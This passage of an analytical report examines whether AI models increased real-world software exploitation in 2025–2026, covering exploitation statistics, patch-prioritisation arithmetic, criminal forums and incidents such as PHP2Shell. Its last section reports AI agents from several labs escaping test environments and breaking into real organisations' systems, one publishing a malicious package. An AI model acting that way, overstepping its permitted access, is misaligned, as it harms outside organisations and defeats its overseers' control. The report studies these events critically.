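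The totals also depend on who compiles them. For the same six months in which VulnCheck counted 495 exploited flaws, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counted 239. Evidence from software makers is sometimes contradictory. Ryan Dewhurst, whose company KEVIntel tracks exploitation, has seen makers deny that anyone was exploiting a flaw while publishing traces of real attacks in the same notice (Help Net Security's *200 new CVEs a day and no realistic way to patch them* (2026)). A flaw qualifies for a list once anyone has exploited it, so one that a spy agency used against a single embassy counts the same as one that criminals used against 10,000 shops.

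### How rare exploitation is

Mosk found that attackers had exploited 0.9% of flaws within two months of publication and 1.0% within three. The share rises slightly with more time. By late October, attackers had exploited about 1.5% of the flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026, and 2.4% of those in the Glasswing firms' products.

Other published percentages seem to conflict with this because they measure different things. Garrity gives 1.4%. Google's threat-intelligence group found that attackers had exploited 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Microsoft gives about 0.5% (Cybernews' *Attackers exploit just 0.5% of disclosed vulnerabilities*).

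| Source | Share | Exploited flaws counted | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosk | 1.0% | Used within three months of publication | Flaws published since January 2024 and public for at least three months |
| VulnCheck | 1.4% | First known use in the first half of 2026, whatever the flaw's age | Flaws published in the first half of 2026 |
| Google | 0.23% | Disclosed in 2026 and used by August | Flaws disclosed from January to August 2026 |
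| Microsoft | 0.5% | Used in attacks since 1999 | About 383,000 flaws disclosed since 1999 |

Mosk's figure is the best for planning because it allows every flaw the same amount of time to be attacked. Google's figure is low partly because a flaw published in late August had only days to be attacked before the count ended. Microsoft's figure covers more than 20 years before CISA's list existed.

The base rate of exploitation seems to hold for flaws found with AI. Garrity traced 1,061 such flaws and found that attackers had used 14, or 1.3%. That share will probably rise, because many of the flaws were only a few months old. Flaws found with AI may be more severe than average. Google found that half of the flaws it thought AI had discovered let an attacker run code on the machine, compared with 26% of the rest, but it attributed much of the difference to researchers pointing their tools at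 important software.

### Exploited flaws before and after the launches

Any change caused by attackers having powerful models should appear mostly from August onward, after the release of Kimi K3's weights. April is the wrong month to look for it, because attackers couldn't use Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came with filters.

The growth in exploited flaws seems to have continued at about the same rate in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck counted 768 newly exploited flaws in 2024 and 884 in 2025, a rise of 15% (Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026)). It counted 495 in the first half of 2026, 15% more than the 432 in the first half of 2025 (Infosecurity Magazine's *Third of Exploited Vulnerabilities Weaponized Within a Day of Disclosure* (2025)). The earlier growth was partly due to a change in what was counted, because companies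 that protect WordPress sites had begun to issue many more CVEs for its add-ons. In the first half of 2026, attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, close to the figures for the same period in 2024 (196) and 2025 (194).

Google's count rose more. It found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, an average of 18 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or 10.5 a month. Zero-days already used in attacks rose from eight a month to 11. The other flaws, which attackers began exploiting after a fix or announcement, therefore rose from about 2.5 a month to seven. Google thought it "possible" that attackers were using AI to study patches and published exploit code, but it had no direct evidence of how often they did.

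There were 22 zero-days in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Without August, the monthly average for 2026 is about nine, barely above 2025. August was the first full month in which anyone could run Kimi K3, but that is weak evidence that the model was responsible. Attackers often prepare zero-days long before they use them, and zero-days tend to be detected in batches because one campaign can use several.

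The largest change is in VulnCheck's list. By mid-November the company had added 1,363 flaws in 2026, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). Subtracting the 495 added in the first half of the year, about 80 a month, leaves 868 for the next four and a half months, about 190 a month. Zero Day Clock, a public website that merges VulnCheck's list with three others, showed only 674 newly listed flaws for the first eight months. If both totals are right, VulnCheck added flaws at about its earlier rate in July and August, and about half of its 2026 total came after the end of August.

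Such a sudden jump could reflect a change in attackers' behavior or in how VulnCheck collects evidence. The company now actively looks for attacks as well as keeping records of them. In November it published many of the more than 100 new CVEs for OpenEMR, a free program for medical records, put vulnerable copies online in seven countries and recorded more than 1,000 attacks on them in 23 days. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers used eight flaws, five of them within 24 hours of their CVEs being assigned. VulnCheck added all eight to its list. The attacks were real, but hardly any would have appeared in statistics without the company's CVEs and decoys.

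Other records kept by other people also rose, though by less.

| Measure | Earlier period | Later period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly exploited flaws (VulnCheck) | 432, first half of 2025 | 495, first half of 2026 | +15% |
| Flaws disclosed and exploited (Google) | 10.5 a month, 2025 | 18 a month, January to August 2026 | about +70% |
| Zero-days (Google) | 8 a month, 2025 | 11 a month, January to August 2026 | about +40% |
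| Newly exploited flaws (VulnCheck) | about 80 a month, first half of 2026 | about 190 a month, July to mid-November 2026 | more than doubled |

CISA's list, the most selective, also grew. Cisco's research unit Talos found that CISA had added 37% more flaws than a year earlier, while published CVEs rose by 105% (Hinton, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, 2026). Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reported that 21% more Windows users and 37% more Linux users encountered exploits in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second (CNews, *Число критических уязвимостей в III квартале 2026 г. выросло в 2,5 раза*, 2026).

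Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 disagreed, saying in October that company boards were confusing the explosion in AI-driven discovery with "actual exploitation, which hasn't materialized", according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026). He noted that only 8% of the threat reports Rapid7 followed mentioned AI as a working part of an attack. The true share could be higher, since investigators often can't tell whether a model helped. Beek is right that exploitation has grown much less than discovery by most counts, but his statement is too strong for the autumn, when VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws grew about as fast as the number of published ones.

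The best evidence of a change is the growth in attacks on flaws that were already public, because Google's and VulnCheck's figures both show it. If this growth lasts, it could refute Lindner's claim that Mythos changes nothing. It doesn't show that attackers had become more skilled, because the number of published flaws more than doubled over the same period, which gave attackers more to copy from even if they worked as before.

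### The time between disclosure and attack

VulnCheck's median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. This is the most quoted sign that attackers have sped up. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) groups the flaws by age, and their ages explain most of the fall.

| Age of the flaw at its first known use | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
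|---|---|---|
| Published that day, or not yet published | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |
| **Total** | **884** | **495** |

Attackers began exploiting 38% of the recorded flaws within a month of publication in 2025 and 39% in the first half of 2026, almost the same share. The median age at exploitation fell mainly because a smaller share of the flaws were more than a year old. A surge in new flaws would have that effect even if attackers worked no faster, because more of the flaws they exploited would be recent.

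The rate nearly doubled for flaws that attackers began using between one and 31 days after publication, with 80 in all of 2025 and 75 in only half of 2026. This fits Google's finding that most of the growth came from flaws that were already public. Over the same period, the share that attackers used on or before publication day returned to its 2024 level of about 23%. That share isn't an exact measure of zero-days, because Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that attackers used some of these flaws after a company had announced them but before the CVE was published.

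VulnCheck says the delay has shortened further since the summer. In one case, the company published flaws in a controller for supermarket refrigerators, and the first attempt to exploit them on one of its decoys came an hour and 40 minutes later. Rapid7's average of three days for the third quarter isn't directly comparable with VulnCheck's median of 80, because it covers 43 serious, newly exploited flaws, whereas VulnCheck's figure includes flaws that were many years old.

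Organisations were already falling behind attackers before 2026. Verizon, the American telecoms company, publishes a yearly study of data breaches, and its 2026 edition covers October 2024 to November 2025. The median time that organisations took to patch a flaw on CISA's list had risen from 32 days to 43, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. Microsoft's figures range from about two weeks for Windows workstations to more than a year for some network equipment. An organisation that takes 43 days to patch is too late for every flaw in the first two rows of the table, which contain nearly two in five of the flaws.

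### Break-ins and ransomware

Verizon also found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, which for the first time put flaws ahead of stolen passwords. All of those breaches happened before Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview came out. Most breaches still began with the more ordinary weaknesses that practitioners such as Elze blamed. But software flaws were already becoming a more common way in before the launches, so a further rise in Verizon's next edition would not by itself show that the new models caused it.

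Attacks that trick people without using a software flaw remained common in 2026. In the second quarter, 31.8% of the incidents Rapid7 handled involved fake "prove you are human" pages or similar instructions that lead users to run a malicious command, according to Help Net Security's *8,539 reasons to rethink how vulnerabilities get patched* (2026).

Ransomware is usually measured by the number of victims that gangs name on their "leak sites" to press them to pay. Rapid7 counted 881 American victims in the second quarter of 2026 and 1,112 in the third, a rise of 26%. Victims who pay quickly may never appear on these sites, and gangs can exaggerate. Two neighbouring quarters are also too few to tell a new trend from ordinary swings, especially when two gangs, The Gentlemen and Qilin, accounted for 681 of the names in Rapid7's ranking of groups.

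The link between ransomware and newly found flaws is even harder to trace. Of the 75 flaws that CISA added between April and June, 14 were known to have been used in ransomware attacks (Sethuraman (2026), in *What Attackers Actually Exploited*). That number will probably grow, because investigators often connect a flaw to a gang long after the first attack.

Attackers' goals in exploiting flaws have changed more clearly. On VulnCheck's decoys, attempts to steal passwords and digital keys rose from about 1% of all exploitation in January to between 25% and 35% in September and October, according to Help Net Security's *Credential harvesting goes from fringe activity to major exploitation trend* (2026). Monthly attempts rose from about 17,000 in July to 99,000 in October. But 68,000 of October's attempts used a single flaw with a 2025 CVE number, so a few people with a good script could have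 produced most of the increase.

Since May, some of these thieves have looked for the keys that companies use to access paid AI services. VulnCheck recorded 1,085 attempts to steal OpenAI keys and 778 to steal Anthropic keys. A stolen key lets a criminal use a model at the owner's expense and under the owner's name, though the provider's filters still apply.

### What criminals told each other

A study of cybercrime forums looked at what attackers think of AI, which lists of flaws don't show. The researchers followed forum discussions from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 to the end of 2025. Ben Collier, a senior lecturer at the University of Edinburgh, presented the study in London at the annual showcase of the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security. Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking*, which reported the talk, doesn't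 give the number of forums or posts.

Sellers on the forums offered "dark AI" products, which they described as language models for crime that they had either built themselves or heavily retrained and freed from safety rules. Members were enthusiastic at first, but Collier said the products had made little impact.

Ordinary commercial tools attracted more interest. Many aspiring criminals tried ChatGPT and Claude, including products meant to turn beginners into competent programmers, and "excitedly" reported their findings. Most lacked the basic technical skills to use the tools for crime. Generating code is of little help to someone who can't tell whether a program works or what to do with a stolen password.

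Cybercriminals did find uses for AI in hobby projects and in the routine side of the business. Collier pointed out that most of the programming in cybercrime is the same administration and basic engineering that any small start-up needs, rather than hacking. A criminal who wants help with a website or a customer database doesn't have to get round a model's safeguards, because nothing in the request would trigger them. Account bans would also do little to stop this kind of help, and it would not show up in a list of exploited flaws.

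The study is good evidence that chatbots had not turned beginners into capable hackers by 2025. It is much weaker evidence about skilled groups, which have little reason to discuss their methods on a forum that police and researchers read. Members who succeeded may also have stopped posting about it.

It also ended before the release of the models that started the 2026 argument. The main obstacle it found was a lack of basic skill, which newer agents may reduce most. RAND's later finding about novices with a coding agent suggests that this result may already be out of date. In a small sample from the third quarter of 2026, the underground market still looked familiar. Of 63 posts that Rapid7 monitored, 41 advertised access to networks that someone had already broken into, and 14 concerned exploits, most of them for known flaws.

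### Choosing what to fix

Security teams use these records mainly to decide which flaws to fix first. Many start with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10 by how easily someone could exploit it and how much damage that would do. Scores from 7 to 8.9 are rated high, and scores of 9 or above are rated critical. The score vendors usually publish does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw.

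The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, publishes a new estimate every day for every CVE, based on attacks that security companies observe and on features of the flaw, such as its type and whether exploit code is public. FIRST changed the model behind EPSS in June 2026, but Mosk found little difference in average scores for the same flaws.

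Suppose a team used to receive 100 notices of flaws a month and now receives 400. It can fix 60 a month, and attackers will exploit about one of the 400. These numbers are invented, though one in 400 is close to Google's one in 431. Suppose also that 45% of the notices are rated high or critical, roughly the share among all CVEs in November, and that the exploited flaw has an 80% chance of being one of those.

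When there were 100 notices, the team could fix all 45 serious flaws and 15 of the other 55:

chance of fixing the exploited flaw = 0.8 + 0.2 × 15/55 ≈ 85%

With 400 notices, 180 are serious, and the team can fix only a third of them:

chance of fixing the exploited flaw = 0.8 × 60/180 ≈ 27%

The team is as busy as before and follows the same rule, but it now misses the flaw that matters in about three of every four months.

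Now suppose it starts with evidence of exploitation. It first fixes any flaw that a list shows attackers are already using. It spends the rest of its time on the flaws with the highest forecasts, starting with machines that anyone on the internet can reach. If the exploited flaw is already on a list 40% of the time, and the forecasts put it among the team's 60 in 70% of the other cases:

chance of fixing the exploited flaw = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82%

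The 70% is a guess, and a team with poor records of its own machines would do worse. The 40% is more realistic. Mosk found that between 41% and 57% of the exploited flaws in non-Chinese products were already being exploited when they were published.

Real attacks also suggest that severity alone is a poor guide to which flaws attackers exploit. Only 6% of the flaws that attackers used to steal passwords and keys from VulnCheck's decoys were of medium severity, but they accounted for 23% of the attempts. The type of flaw is a better guide. According to Microsoft, flaws that let an attacker run code on a server make up 20% of all disclosed flaws and 37% of exploited ones, while flaws that let someone plant a malicious script in a web page make up 15% of disclosed flaws and 4% of exploited ones.

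The US government has moved in the same direction. On 10 June CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off the others. According to Tenable, which sells vulnerability management software, the order takes into account whether a machine is exposed, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much damage it would do. Agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days and check whether anyone has already broken in, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside.

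Evidence of exploitation can be missing or misleading. By 4 December CISA hadn't listed any of the OpenEMR flaws, so a clinic that relied on its list of exploited flaws would have had no warning. Public exploit code, one of the signs used in forecasts, is also becoming less reliable. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that fake AI-written exploits are now common for well-known flaws, and that many supposed exploits contain no exploit code at all.

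### When the old rate stops being safe

The example assumed that attackers still exploit only one flaw per month when notices rise from 100 to 400. If they instead exploit 1% of published flaws, they will exploit four. The evidence-based rule misses 18% of exploited flaws, so the team would miss almost nine a year instead of about two. The team would therefore miss more exploited flaws as more flaws are published, even if the percentage exploited stayed the same. VulnCheck's share was still about 1.4% in November, after the number of CVEs had passed 100,000 and more than doubled in a year (KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026)).

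Faster attacks can make the rule fail even if the number of exploited flaws stays the same. A team that picks the right flaw but takes two weeks to fix it will be too late if the attack comes on the second day. It would do better to take the machine off the internet or block the attack at the firewall until the patch is ready.

Forecasts could also fail because they are based on past attacks. If models make it easy to exploit flaws that used to take too much effort, attackers will start using flaws with low scores. A model that can chain several minor flaws into one serious attack, as Mythos Preview did with Linux, would make each flaw's score less informative. The first sign of this failure would be a growing share of exploited flaws that had low forecasts the day before the first attack. A team can track this share for its own software each month, and it would be a better warning than the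 total number of CVEs.

The 1% figure covers flaws across all software and all victims, so it was never a safe guide for an organisation that a particular attacker wants to break into. Such an organisation should fix exposed systems even when the forecasts are low.

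## Incidents cited as proof

A list of exploited flaws rarely shows whether an attacker used AI. Investigators who look closely at one incident can sometimes tell, so people on both sides of the argument rely on a few well-known cases. Most of these cases come from AI companies, which can see what people ask their models to do and decide how much of it to publish.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

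In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed the Chinese state-sponsored campaign in which its coding agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The company spent ten days tracing the activity, closing accounts as it found them and notifying the affected organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, lists technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets.

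Anthropic gave two examples of how the group divided the work. In one, the model spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to use it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the result. In the other, the model spent two to six hours on a stolen database and a person spent five to 20 minutes. In both examples, the person worked for about 3 to 6% as long as the model.

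These figures don't count the work of building the software that broke the operation into tasks and fed them to the model. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people built this software and that it was the hardest part. He thought the same campaign would have taken a team of about ten without AI. If he is right, the model made up for a shortage of operators' time, which probably limits many groups more than a shortage of flaws to exploit.

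Some later accounts overstated the breaches. CyberScoop began its article by reporting that the group had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had counted about 30 targets and only a few breaches.

Many security professionals were unimpressed. A company that describes an attack normally publishes "indicators of compromise", traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can look for on their own networks, but Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that there was "nothing in the report" that defenders could act on, and that existing tools already detected the techniques it described. The Stack quoted a specialist known as djnn, who complained that Anthropic hadn't said which tools the group used, what it stole or how a security team could recognise an AI agent on its network. A month earlier,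 the security firm Volexity had published such traces for a different group that it believed was using language models.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. That helps those organisations defend themselves, but it doesn't let anyone else check the account. The attribution to China is hard to check for the same reason. Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, the choice of targets, and the attackers' working hours of nine to six, with weekends and a Chinese holiday off. He said there was further evidence he couldn't disclose.

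Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, went further and accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models "regulated out of existence". Meta had built much of its AI strategy on releasing open models, so he had a stake in the argument. The researcher known as the Grugq asked why Chinese hackers needed an American company's model if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought the group might have wanted to be caught, to show Washington what it could do. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better at the work than the models the group could have run privately.

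Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wrote that "we still don't know which tasks were truly accelerated by AI" and which ordinary hacking tools could have done. This is the most important objection for judging how much risk AI added. Anthropic had acknowledged that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, reported that some experts wanted defenders to invest at once, while others thought the model's role was unclear.

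The case is good evidence that attackers use AI models. Even among those who mocked the report, few disputed that the group had used Claude, and a researcher at the security company Huntress found it interesting that attackers were automating "the boring stuff" this way. The case is weaker evidence about harm, because Anthropic didn't name the victims or describe how the thefts harmed them. It shows that a state group was already handing over much of its work to a commercially available model, but the campaign took place before Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came out, so it can't show that either launch changed anything.

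### What Anthropic reported a year later

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It reports that the way of working Anthropic had described in November 2025 had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, including people working alone.

In one case, a Russian-speaking espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Other researchers have linked it to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. The attackers copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. Other cases involve suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. They took more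 than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment-card records. In another theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours.

These cases are much better evidence of harm than the 2025 campaign because Anthropic described what the attackers took. They are also somewhat easier to check, since Anthropic provided indicators of compromise for the Russian operation and Microsoft had described one of that operation's theft methods in July.

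Whether AI increased the harm is less certain. ShinyHunters was known for large thefts before it used agents, so some of these might have happened anyway. Anthropic tried to measure "uplift", its term for how much more harm attackers caused with AI than they would have without it. It concluded that campaigns like these would have required many skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic was judging attacks that used its own model, although its conclusion isn't obviously flattering to the company.

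None of the attackers used Fable or a Mythos-class model, apart from one case of "distillation", in which someone tries to copy a model's abilities. They used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which Anthropic sells more freely. Anthropic credited the safeguards on its strongest models for this. But the cases suggest that attackers can do a great deal of damage without those models, as Lindner and Elze had argued in April. An attacker blocked by Fable's safeguards could also have moved to Kimi K3 without Anthropic seeing it.

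Anthropic wrote that many commentators focus on AI developing exploits, but that the risk is more pronounced across the attack as a whole, because attackers can work faster and against more targets. That complicates using these cases as evidence about Mythos Preview, which became famous for finding flaws and writing exploits.

### Google's criminal zero-day

On 11 May 2026 Google's threat-intelligence group reported that criminals had used AI to build a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), this was the first confirmed case. The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page, and it let an attacker bypass two-factor authentication, the second check after a password. The criminals planned to use it against many victims at once, but mistakes in carrying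 out the plan probably hindered them. Google told the software's maker, which released a patch.

Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026) reported that Google had ruled out Mythos Preview and didn't believe the criminals had used its own model, Gemini, but hadn't identified the model they did use.

Google inferred that a model had been used partly from the exploit itself, which contained tutorial-style explanations and a made-up severity score. These are convincing signs that a model wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. Google may have had other evidence that a model found the flaw. A criminal who deleted the explanations before using the exploit would have left investigators much less evidence, so Google's first case probably wasn't the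 first to happen.

Nine days later, Vicens cited the case as one reason for growing worry about AI and hacking. In the same article, Kaiser said that most threats did not rely on AI. The OECD keeps a public list of AI incidents with AI-generated summaries. The title of its entry on the case, *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt* (2026), describes a major attempted attack, and the summary mentions "exploits" in the plural. Google had reported one exploit, with no known victims.

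The case is evidence that criminals are trying to use AI in the way Stamos had feared, but so far it is not evidence of harm. Sceptics can point out that the criminals made mistakes and didn't need Mythos. That is only partly reassuring, because it means a model criminals could already get was good enough to help them.

### PHP2Shell

PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found two flaws in it that could let a stranger take over a server. Both received a severity score of 9.2 out of 10. In ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, the consultant Daniel Card said that a person had decided where the model should look, based on a similar bug from 2004.

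Other researchers had found the underlying problem in 2024, but nobody could exploit it then. According to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*, work on a repair "stalled and restarted repeatedly" at the PHP Foundation, which had one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors. The model therefore seems to have helped mainly with turning a known defect into a working attack. That is worrying for software owners, because many programs contain old bugs that nobody fixed for the same reason.

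The researchers, the foundation and OpenAI planned to give large hosting companies time to prepare before announcing the flaws, but information about them leaked early in several ways. *PHP2Shell*, by the web-traffic filtering company Fastly, combines the foundation's account of the leak with Fastly's own records of the first scans. *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP* (Richter, 2026) quotes Amazon on an even earlier attempt.

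| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | One of Amazon's decoy servers records an attempt to use the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers begin to circulate on social media |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake, then deletes it |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after PHP2Shell |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software security company, releases repaired copies of PHP |
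| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP publishes the official fixes, a day earlier than planned |

Some of the people involved meant well. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reported that a self-employed consultant apologised for posting the CVE numbers, which a contact had said weren't secret. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended his company's early release, saying he had consulted several researchers first.

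Britain's NCSC advised owners who couldn't install the fix to take their systems offline. London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia did so, and Australia's cybersecurity agency took down the website that carried its own advice. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis closed its popular database of economic statistics, and banks in Japan also went offline. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) quotes OpenAI, whose model had helped find the flaws, as calling them "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory".

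Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, said that his company had seen thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement and millions by that night. Yet Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reported a day later that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful break-in. (The BSI is Germany's federal cybersecurity office.)

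The millions of attempts were a poor measure of danger. In the first day and a half, about a third of the requests that Fastly recorded from tools named after PHP2Shell were labelled as defensive, such as checks for whether a server had the fix. Attackers could fake those labels, but many companies were certainly scanning. AI had helped an expert find a real danger, but it also helped many others add to the confusion. Beek, of Rapid7, told ITPro that many of the exploits in circulation were clearly AI-generated by people who lacked the expertise to make them work.

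Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* dates the first confirmed successful attack to 26 October, against decoy servers run by the researcher Adel Karimi. SC Media UK's headline was *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. About three weeks after the fix, Card knew of only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly through Palo Alto Networks firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet. He added that nobody can see the whole internet and that earlier break-ins might still come to light.

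One of those break-ins was serious. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* describes an attacker who got from such a firewall into user accounts on a network affiliated with the US government. Unit 42, which belongs to the firewall's maker, attributed the activity to a Chinese-speaking attacker. A flaw that takes too much effort to attract criminals looking for thousands of victims can still be worth using for an attacker who wants to get into one particular network. The flaws could also expose passwords without leaving an obvious trace, and thieves often use stolen passwords weeks later, so the number of victims may rise.

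### Why the mass attack didn't come

Whittaker (2026) admitted in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that he had expected a wave of mass hacking. He gave much of the credit to the secrecy before the announcement, which largely held long enough for the biggest hosting companies to prepare.

Good preparation can't be the whole explanation, because many owners hadn't patched. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* tracked 87,865 websites that didn't yet show a repaired version the day after the fix came out. On networks where the hosting company installs updates for its customers, 95.6% showed a repaired version within two days. On cloud servers, whose owners install their own updates, 12.5% did within two days and 22.7% within two weeks. Some owners may have installed a repair that didn't change the version number, which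 IPinfo couldn't detect, but attackers still had plenty of vulnerable targets.

A more likely reason is that the exploit is hard to use. An attacker has to adapt it to each server, and failed attempts tend to crash the program. In *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, the security company Hacktron gave five models a working exploit and asked them to adapt it to an isolated server running MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 got only part of the way in more than 20 hours, and Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash didn't complete the first step.

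The result suggests that the companies' restrictions on their best models may have helped limit the damage. But it covers only one target, and a model that fails once might succeed on another try. Hacktron also pointed out that the risk of prison and the difficulty of selling many kinds of stolen data would discourage attackers even if they had a perfect tool.

The attempt on 17 October, three days before the CVE numbers and Calif's video appeared, remains unexplained. Amazon didn't know how the attacker had learned of the flaws. Whittaker thought that highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. If they found them, it would be evidence that defenders and attackers find the same flaws, and that fixing PHP quickly was worth the trouble. A leak seems at least as likely, given how many companies had to know in advance. The foundation's director, Elizabeth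 Barron, said there had been no reported exploitation before the fix, which is compatible with Amazon's account if the attempt on its decoy failed.

PHP2Shell is strong evidence of what models can do, since a researcher working with one built an attack that people had missed for years. The evidence about its use is mixed, because most of the people who rushed to try the exploit couldn't make it work. By mid-November, the most visible harm was probably the disruption from owners taking their own websites down, though some of them may have been right to do it, given what they knew that day. Trade journalists were still debating in December whether the episode had been an emergency. For example, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) has the subtitle "Real emergency or mass hysteria?"

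### Break-ins without an attacker

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies admitted that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents, all of which happened during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package into a public software repository, where other people's programs could have downloaded it.

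Meta confirmed a case that CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). The Indian Express reported a case involving Google's Gemini in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

Nobody at these companies wanted to rob or spy on the victims. The difficulty of laundering money, the risk of prison and the need for a victim worth the effort usually limit attacks, but they don't apply to a model in a test. It breaks in because someone gave it a task that involves breaking in and failed to confine it to the practice target. The remedy is simpler than for crime, since the company can disconnect the test. The victim also knows afterwards who was responsible, which is rare for victims of a skilled criminal.

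Restricting access to a model does little to prevent such accidents, which can happen before anyone outside the company uses it. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos 5, and the model still got out during a test. These break-ins would not count as added harm from a release, because they would happen whether or not the company released the model.

On capability, the incidents answer one objection to the test results from simulated networks, which is that those networks often have no defenders. The models got into real organisations, but these weren't expecting them, so the incidents don't show that the models could get into a well-defended bank. We also can't work out how likely such an accident is without knowing how many tests ran with an open connection and ended harmlessly. On use, the incidents are not evidence of how criminals use the models. They harmed real organisations, but the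 harm came from the developers' own work and not from a change in who attacks or why.

Security professionals disagreed mostly about what had gone wrong. Anthropic judged its models' behaviour misaligned, meaning it departed from what the company wanted. The company concluded that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. A safety researcher reads this as a warning about the model, while many security professionals take it as a warning about the test, because they have long assumed that anything dangerous on a connected machine will get out.

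LeCun took the second view of the Hugging Face case. He shared a comparison to an airline whose plane crashed after the airline told the autopilot to fly into the ground and removed the systems that prevent crashes. Martin complained that a popular retelling of the incident as an epic adventure had drawn far more attention than a technical rebuttal arguing that the agents had done exactly what their set-up encouraged.

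Martin was also scathing about the outside investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. He acknowledged that some of the best AI safety researchers had written its report on the Hugging Face incident, published on 26 August, but noted that nobody with cybersecurity expertise had contributed. METR later advertised for a security forensics analyst and disclosed that someone had attacked its systems through a weakness in an AI-written app. Martin's objection doesn't make METR's findings about the agents wrong, but what a forensics specialist would look for, such as how far the agents got and what they left behind, matters more to the victim than an account of the agents' reasoning.

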